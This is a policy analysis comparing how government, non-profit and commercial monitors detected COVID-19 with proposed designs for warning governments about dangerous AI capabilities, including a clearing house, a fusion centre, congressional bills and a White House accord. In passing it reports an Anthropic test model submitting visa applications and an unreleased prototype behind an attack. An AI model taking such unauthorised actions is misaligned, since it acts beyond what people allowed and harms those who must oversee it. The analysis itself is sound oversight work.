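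Government agencies and private firms have access to different information, so each has an advantage in detecting certain dangers. An agency is better placed to learn what a foreign government is planning, as US intelligence was before the invasion of Ukraine. A security company can see an attack on its customers' networks before any official does. Neither kind of access helps much with an unreleased AI model unless the developer cooperates.

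Commercial providers are probably better at giving paying customers practical advice quickly. Their accuracy is less of a problem than their choice of subjects, because they have little reason to look for dangers to people who will never be customers. Officials can order a government agency to investigate those dangers, but they can also order it to look mainly at foreign models. Independent researchers such as Citizen Lab can fill some of the gaps that both leave, though they have far less money.

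## What did epidemic monitoring show about each kind of operator?

In December 2019, a government team, a non-profit and a company that were watching for new diseases all noticed COVID-19 within about twelve hours of one another. They differed much more in whom they told. The government team had almost stopped sending international alerts, the company warned its clients, and the non-profit told everyone but nearly ran out of money a few years later. The case is useful because different kinds of operator rarely face the same danger at the same time, but it involves only one event and one organisation of each kind.

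### Canada's government network

The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) is a team in Canada's Public Health Agency that searches the world's news for signs of outbreaks, chemical leaks and other threats to health. In 2020, the health minister appointed a panel to review it. According to *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021), software collected about 7,000 articles a day, 84% of them from a commercial news database, and discarded about half. Analysts, who together read nine languages, reviewed the rest. They worked from 6 am to midnight on weekdays and from 2 pm on Sundays, so they might not see news that broke on a Saturday until the next day.

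The team shared its findings in two main ways. Its Daily Report summarised five to ten articles for just under 500 Canadian officials. An Alert was an email with a link to one worrying article, sent to 982 subscribers, more than half of them abroad. Foreign subscribers did not receive the Daily Report, so without an Alert they had to search the network's database themselves.

GPHIN issued 887 Alerts in 2009, the year of the swine flu pandemic, and between 21 and 61 a year from 2015 to 2018. In 2019 it issued one, in May, about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda. The next came in August 2020.

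The number of Alerts fell after the agency began, without telling subscribers, to require a senior manager's approval for each one. The Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) dates this change to 2018. The panel dates it to early 2019 and saw emails from that April in which staff still discussed it as pending, so the later date seems more likely.

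The agency's reasons for doing this are less clear. Officials told the Auditor General that they wanted to ensure "appropriate awareness of and response to emerging issues". The External Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021) says some senior leaders worried that other countries would read an Alert as Canada's official position. Some managers directly above the team could not say what Alerts were for. The panel found no written record of who had asked for the change or why. In one case, a director general stopped an Alert that the analysts had recommended and gave no reason.

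A public agency that warns about AI could easily have the same worry, because an alert about a foreign company's model can look like an accusation by the agency's government.

### Did the missing Alerts matter?

A GPHIN analyst noticed reports of pneumonia in Wuhan at 10:30 pm Eastern time on 30 December 2019, and the team included them in the next morning's Daily Report. On 1 January the team sent managers a special report. Theresa Tam, Canada's chief public health officer, and the agency's president both acted on it that morning, and Tam told the provinces' chief medical officers the next day. The panel saw no evidence that GPHIN could have spotted the outbreak sooner.

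The foreign subscribers received no Alert, even after the virus had spread beyond China. Officials told the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, that one was unnecessary because other sources had shared the news by the end of December. Hogan made a similar point to a parliamentary committee, saying that people standing outside a burning house no longer need the smoke detector, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The defence is reasonable because the news was public, but an agency that uses it is depending on others to detect the outbreak.

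Officials also said that the analysts had not proposed an Alert. The analysts may have agreed that it was unnecessary, or perhaps the approval change had discouraged them from asking. The panel found that the change had caused them "significant distress" and that its "corrosive effect" was still apparent two years later.

The agency made a more serious mistake after the warning. It prepared five rapid risk assessments between January and mid-March, and none considered whether the disease could become a pandemic. The first four rated the disease's impact as low. The agency raised the rating to high on 16 March, when Canada already had 401 confirmed cases. GPHIN's analysts did not assess risk, and the panel found that they had poor links to the people who did, so even excellent detection would not have corrected the mistake.

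### When companies owned the government's software

GPHIN also relied on contractors for years. Under a 2002 agreement with the government, a translation company called Alis Technologies contributed about C$1 million of work to the software in return for the right to sell it for uses outside public health. Alis went bankrupt the following year, and another company, NStein, took over. By 2010 NStein and its new parent company, Open Text, owned the whole system, including the intellectual property. The health agency then had to go through the contractor for every change, which was slow and expensive.

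The government rebuilt the system with its own National Research Council between 2015 and 2019 for C$7.9 million. It regained control but did not maintain the software well. The council kept fixing bugs, but by 2021 the health agency had installed none of the fixes made since autumn 2018. Analysts complained that the system froze and crashed.

Bloodworth and colleagues accepted that the government had a poor record with new technology, but advised against outsourcing GPHIN entirely because they considered health surveillance a fundamental duty of government. They recommended that the agency work with companies and universities on the software but keep the essential intellectual property and the ability to change the system quickly. An AI agency that hired a company to build its testing software would need the same terms.

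### ProMED

ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, began in 1994 as a free email list. The International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), a non-profit, took it over in 1999. ProMED relies more on people than on software. Specialists in human, animal and plant diseases screen reports from readers, the media and governments, add comments, and publish the results.

ProMED's first post on the new disease, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), is timestamped 11:59 pm on 30 December. The time is probably US Eastern, because the post quotes Chinese news from the morning of 31 December. The post consists mainly of two machine-translated news reports about an urgent notice from Wuhan's health authority that had spread online. The second report mentions 27 cases, seven of them critical.

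A moderator who had worked on SARS, a deadly coronavirus that spread from China in 2003, wrote that the online discussion was "very reminiscent" of the early SARS rumours. The moderator asked whether hospitals had tested for influenza and SARS, and invited readers to send more information. The public post gave an early reason to worry without claiming to identify the disease.

ProMED's success did not bring it secure funding. Its income fell from nearly $3 million in 2020 to about $1.3 million in 2021, according to *ProMED, an early warning system on disease outbreaks, appears near collapse* (2023). ISID, the society that runs ProMED, wrote in *Important Updates to ProMED* (2023) that an appeal for $1 million had raised $20,000. ProMED's usual funders had switched to paying for particular projects, assuming that governments and international bodies would cover the running costs. Some government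 bodies and businesses were also taking its data in breach of its terms. ISID restricted searches of old posts and announced that it would charge for subscriptions.

On 3 August 2023, 21 of ProMED's 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike, and three more soon signed their letter, according to Science's *Long-running ProMED email service for alerting world to disease outbreaks* (2023). They said they had lost confidence in ISID and wanted ProMED to find a new home. *Organization behind ProMed defends move to subscription-based model* (2023) reports that nobody had told them about the subscription plan and that ISID owed them money. ISID admitted that it had paid people late and communicated badly, but called subscriptions "the only viable path forward". It said nobody who praised ProMED had offered lasting support. ProMED survived, and in November 2025 ISID was still asking for donations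 to sustain it.

ProMED's funding trouble is common among free services, because each government or company that benefits can hope that another will pay. Charging for access would have brought in money but shut out some health workers in poorer countries, who are among the people best placed to report a new outbreak.

### BlueDot

BlueDot is a Toronto company founded by Kamran Khan, an infectious disease physician. Its software sifted 100,000 articles and online posts a day in 65 languages, and its staff reviewed what the software flagged, according to Fortune (2020). On 31 December the software picked up a Chinese article about the 27 patients. The company sent its first alert at 10 am, according to Medical Xpress' *How a Canadian start-up used AI to track China virus* (2020). It also used airline travel records to estimate which cities the disease was likely to reach next.

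BlueDot sent its alert to health workers in Canada and the United States, clients in South-East Asia and some airlines, according to The National's *Coronavirus*. The company's clients included government agencies and hospitals, so the alert probably reached some people who could act on it.

Most of this account comes from Khan or the company, and BlueDot does not appear to have published the alert. The Canadian review panel wrote that BlueDot identified the outbreak at about the same time as GPHIN. This gives the account some support, but the panel had interviewed Khan and one of his colleagues, and did not explain how it had checked the date.

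The company has also given different figures for its lead over the World Health Organization (WHO). BlueDot's *Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it* gives five days, while the company's page for software developers gives nine. Both could be right, because WHO notified governments on 5 January and made a public announcement on 9 January. But ProMED's post came out about ten hours before BlueDot's alert, so the University of Toronto's *U of T infectious disease expert's AI firm* is wrong to call BlueDot the first to warn the world. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* (2019) shows that officials in Hong Kong and Taiwan were also discussing the outbreak openly that day.

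BlueDot's travel forecast is easier to check because the *Journal of Travel Medicine* published it on 14 January 2020, so anyone can compare its list of cities with what happened. Khan told CTV News that the cities at the top of the list, such as Tokyo, Hong Kong and Seoul, were the first the virus reached. The forecast also indicated where to prepare, which neither ProMED's post nor GPHIN's Daily Report did.

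### Does each kind of operator fail in its own way?

| | GPHIN | ProMED | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Government team | Non-profit | Company |
| Timing | Noticed at 10:30 pm on 30 December; reported the next morning | Posted at 11:59 pm on 30 December | Alerted clients at 10 am on 31 December, by its own account |
| Audience | About 500 Canadian officials | Anyone | Clients, then the public on 14 January |
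| Yearly cost | C$2.8 million in 2019–20 | Not known; income of nearly $3 million in 2020 and $1.3 million in 2021 | Not public |
| Main weakness | Managers could stop Alerts without explanation | No steady source of money | Limited audience, and few claims that outsiders can check |

The evidence supports only part of the explanation the table suggests, which is that governments neglect or redirect their monitors, non-profits run short of money, and companies warn only those who pay.

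GPHIN's Alerts stopped because of a management decision that more money would not have prevented. GPHIN was also neglected. Its staff fell from the equivalent of about 16 full-time employees in 2010–11 to 11 in 2019–20, and nobody replaced the technical adviser who left in 2017, but its yearly spending did not collapse.

ProMED's problem was mainly money, although its moderators also blamed poor management. The crisis came more than three years after ProMED's warning about Wuhan, so it did not delay that warning, but a similar crisis in 2019 might have. Non-profits that monitor AI and rely on donations, as METR does, could also run short of money between emergencies, when donors lose interest.

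BlueDot's limited audience did no obvious harm in this case because the same news was free elsewhere. If ProMED had already closed, people who could not afford BlueDot would have depended more on governments and journalists. Governments and nonprofits can limit their audiences too. GPHIN reported the outbreak only to Canadians, and ProMED planned to charge its readers when its money ran out.

The three organisations have also received unequal scrutiny. More is known about GPHIN's failings because the Auditor General and the panel could question officials and read internal documents. ProMED's staff aired their complaints in public. No outside body seems to have examined how many outbreaks BlueDot missed or how many of its alerts were false, so its one famous success is weak evidence of its usual accuracy.

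The three monitors also gave less protection than three independent sources would have, because all of them relied on news reports that appeared within hours of the Wuhan notice. If the notice had stayed secret, all three would probably have been late. Having several monitors gives more protection when they collect different evidence, for example when one has hospital records and another tests travellers.

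### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An outbreak leaves traces that local authorities cannot fully hide, because patients visit several hospitals, doctors talk to one another, and journalists call officials. GPHIN, ProMED and BlueDot could detect those traces from other continents without anyone's permission. A new AI capability may exist only on one developer's computers, which outsiders usually need permission to examine. News monitoring would not find it without a leak, such as an internal memo, which would be the closest equivalent to the Wuhan notice.

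Health monitors can also rely on a treaty, the International Health Regulations, which requires 196 countries to report serious health events to WHO. Since 2007 it has also allowed WHO to ask governments to confirm unofficial reports, such as a rumour on ProMED. No comparable treaty covers AI, and in most countries a developer can ignore a rumour about an unreleased model.

There may also be less time to respond to a dangerous AI capability than to an epidemic. Canada confirmed its first COVID-19 case about four weeks after GPHIN noticed the outbreak, but a developer can release a model worldwide in a day. A detailed public warning about a model's hacking skills could also help attackers, while a warning about an unexplained pneumonia does not help anyone cause one.

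Epidemic monitoring is a better comparison for open-weight models and incidents that users report publicly, since anyone can study them. A free public service like ProMED would be a fairly cheap way to monitor these dangers. GPHIN cost less than C$3 million in most years, a small fraction of UK AISI's budget.

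## How do the proposed government-run designs hold up?

Most of the government-run designs proposed as of December 2026 would get a warning to officials more reliably than today's voluntary arrangements do. But nearly all of them send the warning to a single office or official in the executive branch, who could ignore it. Designs that ask developers to volunteer evidence also tend to limit what the government may do with it, while those that compel developers to give the government access need more skilled staff than it now has.

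### The 2024 clearing house

When researchers find a flaw in software, they usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. In June 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed a similar head start for those who could respond to dangerous AI capabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) divides the work among three groups. "Finders", such as developers' staff, government testers and independent researchers, would report dangerous capabilities they discovered. A government "coordinator" would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them.

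*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter companion memo, would put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It proposed 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, each would get less than four working days of one person's time, even if all 15 staff did nothing else. Working groups would handle the response to each kind of danger, and the president's National Security Council would take over if hundreds or thousands of people might die.

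Developers would have to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would describe their tests, the results and their safeguards, but leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which rivals might want to steal. The office would have no power to stop a model. Kraprayoon and colleagues responded to companies' worries about the burden by saying that only a few large developers would have to report and that the plan would not restrict what they did.

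The plan depended on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which already required developers to report test results to the bureau. The memo warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Congress created neither the office nor a new duty to report. The closest equivalent today is a cybersecurity clearing house that Trump's June 2026 order set up. Companies take part voluntarily, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The clearing house offers no obvious route for reporting a finding about biological weapons.

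The choice of bureau also looks worse than it did in 2024. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline, and developers would be reporting to the office that runs those controls. The memo acknowledged that companies might report more readily to the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI, then CAISSI) because it was part of a non-regulatory body.

The small office would be fairly easy to keep secure. The working groups would be harder to protect, because they would bring in people from other agencies, private companies and civil society.

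The quality of the office's analysis would depend on what developers thought they had to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A developer that feared a penalty for not reporting might report everything, leaving the office with more reports than it could handle. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material and has had trouble managing them. They want a standards body to agree on a common scale for sorting reports by urgency.

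### The AI Threat Fusion Center

The clearing house mainly moves information from developers to the government. Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, thinks developers need information from the government too. A developer may know that its model explains a laboratory technique well, but perhaps only an intelligence agency knows that a group trying to make a weapon is stuck on that technique.

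*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a standing centre where government and developer staff with security clearances would pool their evidence. It would start with biology, where Hersman finds no established channels like those for cyber threats. Developers would share test findings, dangerous prompts and answers, and signs that foreign states were targeting them, but not trade secrets or logs that identify users. The centre would run classified tests, write assessments and warn national security officials, but it would not spy abroad or enforce the law. Hersman models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together the work of several intelligence agencies.

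The centre would remove a legal obstacle that developers cannot overcome through goodwill. US export law restricts the sharing of information that could help someone make a weapon, so a developer that passes on an alarming finding may risk civil or even criminal penalties, and keeping quiet can be safer. Hersman proposes legal protection for developers that share in good faith, and rules on who may receive which information.

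The weakest point of Hersman's proposed centre is accountability. She wants companies and government to govern it together, because she doubts that companies will share much unless they get something in return. But developers would then help run the body that warns about their own models. Asking a company's representative to leave the room when its model came up would not fully solve this, since the other companies might gain from a rival's delay.

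Hersman also expects few people to see the evidence. Most of a developer's staff would lack clearances and see only versions with a lower classification. She proposes no public reports, which would limit leaks, but the public would have to trust Congress to notice if the centre went wrong.

### Would the firewall block action?

Hersman wants a firewall to prevent the government from using shared data for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". The firewall would probably make developers more candid. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of an order, and developers may now hesitate to share evidence that could be used to justify another one.

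An order to hold back a dangerous model may cost its developer more than any fine, so the company could call the order punitive. If the only evidence is the developer's own test, a broad firewall between reporting and punishment would then prevent officials from acting on a danger they knew about.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without a firewall developers report 40% of their dangerous findings and officials can act on 90% of those. Officials then act on 36% of all dangerous findings. A strict firewall might raise reporting to 90%, but if officials had enough separate evidence to act on only 30% of the reported findings, they would act on 27% of the total. A narrower firewall could forbid fines and prosecutions but still allow orders to prevent harm. If developers then reported 70% of findings and officials could act on 90% of those, they would act on 63% of the total.

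American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the space agency NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration is not allowed to use those reports to penalise pilots, except over accidents and crimes, but it can still ground an unsafe aircraft. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that officials could often guess whose model a report described, even if the centre mixed the companies' data together as Hersman suggests.

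A strict firewall would still have some value, because a developer might hold its model back voluntarily and health agencies could prepare without an order. But the government should not agree to a firewall that stops it from blocking a release.

### A weekly council and a fusion point

Jen Easterly led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she proposes that technical leaders from the developers meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and open-weight models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for each was and what to do if it was true. A classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency response or tell the president. The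 proposal needs no new agency or law.

Easterly cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA persuaded competing technology companies to share information about threats, as evidence that this can work. She admits that it was imperfect and thinks it lacked a regular schedule and consequences, so she wants a weekly meeting and a named official.

The council could start within weeks, but a president could end it even faster. Naming one official to receive warnings would make it clear who got them. That would be an improvement on June 2026, when several officials and business leaders competed for influence over the decision on Fable. But the official would work for the president, and Easterly doesn't suggest that anyone outside the executive branch see the warnings. The companies' leaders would also hear about their rivals' near misses and unreleased models, and that information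 could be commercially valuable.

Asking for the most dangerous plausible explanation every week could produce 52 alarming documents a year, and their reader might stop taking them seriously. Easterly would require each assessment to include the evidence against its scenarios, which should help. The council could also give a probability for each scenario and check every few months how accurate its estimates have been.

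The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has since made a more modest proposal. Its national security playbook would, according to Hersman, designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". A single point of contact would have been useful in June, when Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials about Fable. The government could designate an office quickly, but the office would still need staff, secure computers and legal powers. The playbook also proposes a reserve of outside experts whom the government would vet in advance and call up when needed, which could ease the shortage of staff.

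### CAISSI as an adviser

Congress could instead strengthen CAISSI, which some proposals call by its earlier name, CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would write the institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year, about double the institute's regular budget. The institute would test American models by voluntary agreement. Its director could send assessments to the National Security Council without going through the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary would report to two congressional committees each year on new and emerging capabilities.

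The bill has a stricter firewall than Hersman's. No federal, state or local government could use information that a company gave the institute "to regulate an activity" of that company related to the information. This appears to rule out preventive orders as well as penalties, but it protects only the company that supplied the information. If Anthropic reported a weakness in its own model, officials could not use the report to regulate that model, but they apparently could if a competitor such as Amazon reported the same weakness.

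The bill would do little to prevent a repeat of CAISSI's 2026 troubles. The director would decide whether to publish, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term. The institute could not publish anything a company had supplied without that company's consent, which resembles the arrangement that let Anthropic redact METR's best evidence. The section would expire after five years.

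The money is also modest. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule capped it at $20 million. The broader Great American AI Act, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISSI out of the standards institute NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office shows that the Commerce Secretary would also choose the director under this draft. The draft stalled, largely because it would have overridden many state laws.

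Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, because Commerce's main job is to promote growth. The Department of Energy has national security resources, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISI there might replace one conflict of interest with another.

A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISSI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. This would give one public body a clear duty to watch for a danger that METR has so far investigated only with a developer's permission.

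### Three bills with the power to block a model

Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

None of the proposed government-run designs is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

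**The FRONTIER Act** relies on private verifiers that the government licenses. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards. Under the text that she and Obernolte introduced in July, developers would report serious incidents and catastrophic risks, including risks from models they used only internally, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would also have to hire a verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

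A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days. A written finding could extend the suspension by 90 days, and a new finding could renew that extension. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order. This process is much clearer than the letter that took Fable offline. The public would get redacted versions of developers' safety frameworks, reports on new models and audit summaries.

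But Congress might not hear about a referral that the Secretary ignored. The July text mentions sending referrals to state attorneys general who sign up for them, and the president does not control those officials. Sharing referrals with them would also give sensitive findings to more offices that could leak them.

The verifiers have the same basic conflict of interest as other monitors whose clients choose them. The July text includes measures meant to limit it: licensing rules, disclosure of funding and a yearly report by Congress's auditors on the verifiers' independence. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If the government bought this work, its contracting rules might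 well reserve such a value judgment for officials.

The regulator would have a weak legal foundation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, then allows 180 days for all the necessary regulations. That line lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary and doesn't mention Senate confirmation.

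The July bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Kraprayoon and colleagues had wanted the option of lowering it, in case better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The bill's supporters wanted to spare smaller companies, and they say its spending thresholds avoid "one-size-fits-all mandates" (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

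**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, also uses private verifiers, but it makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets them release it unless the Secretary stops them. Under Schiff's bill, a slow or timid regulator would therefore delay safe models instead of letting dangerous ones out. But approval before release would not by itself catch a danger like the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. In September, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

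**The draft SAFE AI Act** goes furthest, by putting government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISSI could also limit how quickly a developer's models improved. The draft would make CAISSI a regulator, whereas the AI Security and Innovation Act would explicitly deny it regulatory power.

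Its sponsors argue that "no industry gets to police itself," as Representative Sara Jacobs put it in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate in September for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. Government evaluators would also avoid the verifiers' conflict of interest, since no developer could hire or dismiss them.

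This may be practical because there are so few frontier developers. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a similar requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISSI had enough staff to keep up. At the 2024 memo's rate of $400,000 per person, six evaluators at each of five developers would cost $12 million a year. That is more than CAISSI's regular budget, and it doesn't include computing or tests of Chinese models.

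Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to share its views. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the business professor David Beim to review its supervision of large banks, and he found its staff too deferential to the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and limits how long they stay at one site. CAISSI could rotate its evaluators too, though each newcomer would need time to learn the developer's systems and would take knowledge of the developer's secrets to the next posting.

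The SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is delay. Hashim and colleagues note that the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not begin work until mid-2028.

| Design | Who collects and analyses | Power over a model | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house (2024) | Developers and other finders report; a Commerce office sorts; working groups verify | None | Commerce office, then other agencies and companies |
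| AI Threat Fusion Center | Developers and intelligence agencies share; a joint centre analyses | None | Cleared officials and company staff |
| Weekly risks council | Developers and agencies, together | None of its own; a White House official can order more tests | One White House official |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISSI, by agreement with developers | None | CAISSI, which may tell the National Security Council |
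| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers and licensed private verifiers | Temporary suspension | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private verifiers | Approval before release | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside developers | Standards, limits and blocking | Commerce Department |

### A biological warning in early 2027

Suppose a developer finishes testing an unreleased model on Monday 1 February 2027, and the results suggest it could seriously help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The testers think there is a one in three chance that the danger is real. Neither the fusion centre nor the SAFE AI Act could be fully working by then, but assume for comparison that both are.

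With Hersman's centre, the testers would tell their managers on Monday, and the company would decide whether to tell anyone else. If it did, a cleared employee with a secure line could alert the centre that evening, though the company's lawyers might prefer to spend a few days checking that the legal protections covered the finding. The centre's analysts could then immediately check whether any known group was looking for this kind of help. They could also warn cleared staff at other developers, who might find the same ability in their own models. A classified test would take longer, because someone would have to install the model on secure computers.

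This would work well if the company was willing to wait. If it wanted to release the model on Friday, the centre could object to the release but not stop it, and the firewall might keep the Commerce Department from using the report. The warning could also fail earlier, if an executive decided that a one-in-three chance was too low to report.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators at the company could learn of a dangerous capability on Monday, perhaps before its executives did. They could tell CAISSI the same day, and the Commerce Secretary could block the model that week without the company's consent. But the Secretary cannot prepare hospitals or find out who is seeking a weapon, so the department would have to pass the warning on to health and intelligence agencies. Hersman's centre would already include the intelligence agencies.

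The main danger to this warning would come from inside the government. An evaluator might defer to the company's scientists, who would know the model better. A Commerce Secretary trying to promote American AI might ask for another month of tests. CAISI's superiors stopped its public reports in 2026 and could tell it to withhold this finding too.

Each person who must approve a warning can stop it. If four people in turn have to pass it on and each does so 80% of the time, it arrives only 41% of the time. With two people, it arrives 64% of the time. Adding a second, independent chain of four people would help about as much as shortening the chain to two, raising the chance to 65%.

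Two reporting chains inside the same administration would not be independent, however, because one instruction from the White House could stop both. Congress could add a second chain to the SAFE AI Act by requiring the evaluators to send any finding this serious to the congressional intelligence committees within 72 hours, whether or not the Commerce Secretary agreed. The committees already handle classified material, so they could receive the details without making them public.

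## How do the proposed private and mixed designs hold up?

Private and mixed designs could start sooner than the regulators proposed in Congress, and some could publish a warning that a government would rather keep quiet. But the design closest to taking effect, the White House accord of September 2026, lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, who has to report only to the developer's board. A clearing house proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would choose the auditor instead. Other designs don't rely on developers, but would collect much less information.

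### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, among other things.
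2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

Because the controls apply during training, they should cover models that a company never releases, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

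Listed US companies have a similar system for their accounts, but its rules include protections that the accord lacks. The board's audit committee hires the auditor, so that managers don't choose who checks them. The auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting. A company that changes its auditor must tell the public within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the old one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these rules. Jay Clayton, who used to run the SEC, is now Director of National Intelligence and chairs the task force that oversees the accord.

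The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

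The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due. Their job is also unclear. Under the September text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), an auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The December statement says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could be a much bigger task. An auditor who checked only the controls might approve a developer whose tests all ran on schedule but were too easy to reveal a dangerous capability.

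A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's report or show it to the government. The signatories did write that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

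### The request for incident reports

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has also asked developers to report when their models misbehave. In October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and one of the task force's three vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to alert the government early to breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

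This could give the government its first regular source of warnings from inside the developers. But most of the listed problems are things that have already happened. A developer whose model could help make a biological weapon, but had not yet done so, might reasonably conclude it had no incident to report.

Michael's role also creates a conflict of interest, because the Defense Department buys some of these companies' models. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, counts Michael among the officials who worry that new regulation could slow development or reduce competition.

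The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

### Is the threat of lawsuits enough?

Members of the task force deny that the accord lacks enforcement power. Curi reports that Scott Kupor, who is also a vice chair, and other officials think external audits and reports to the board create legal risks under securities law that constrain firms about as much as traditional government oversight. Kupor also argues that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete.

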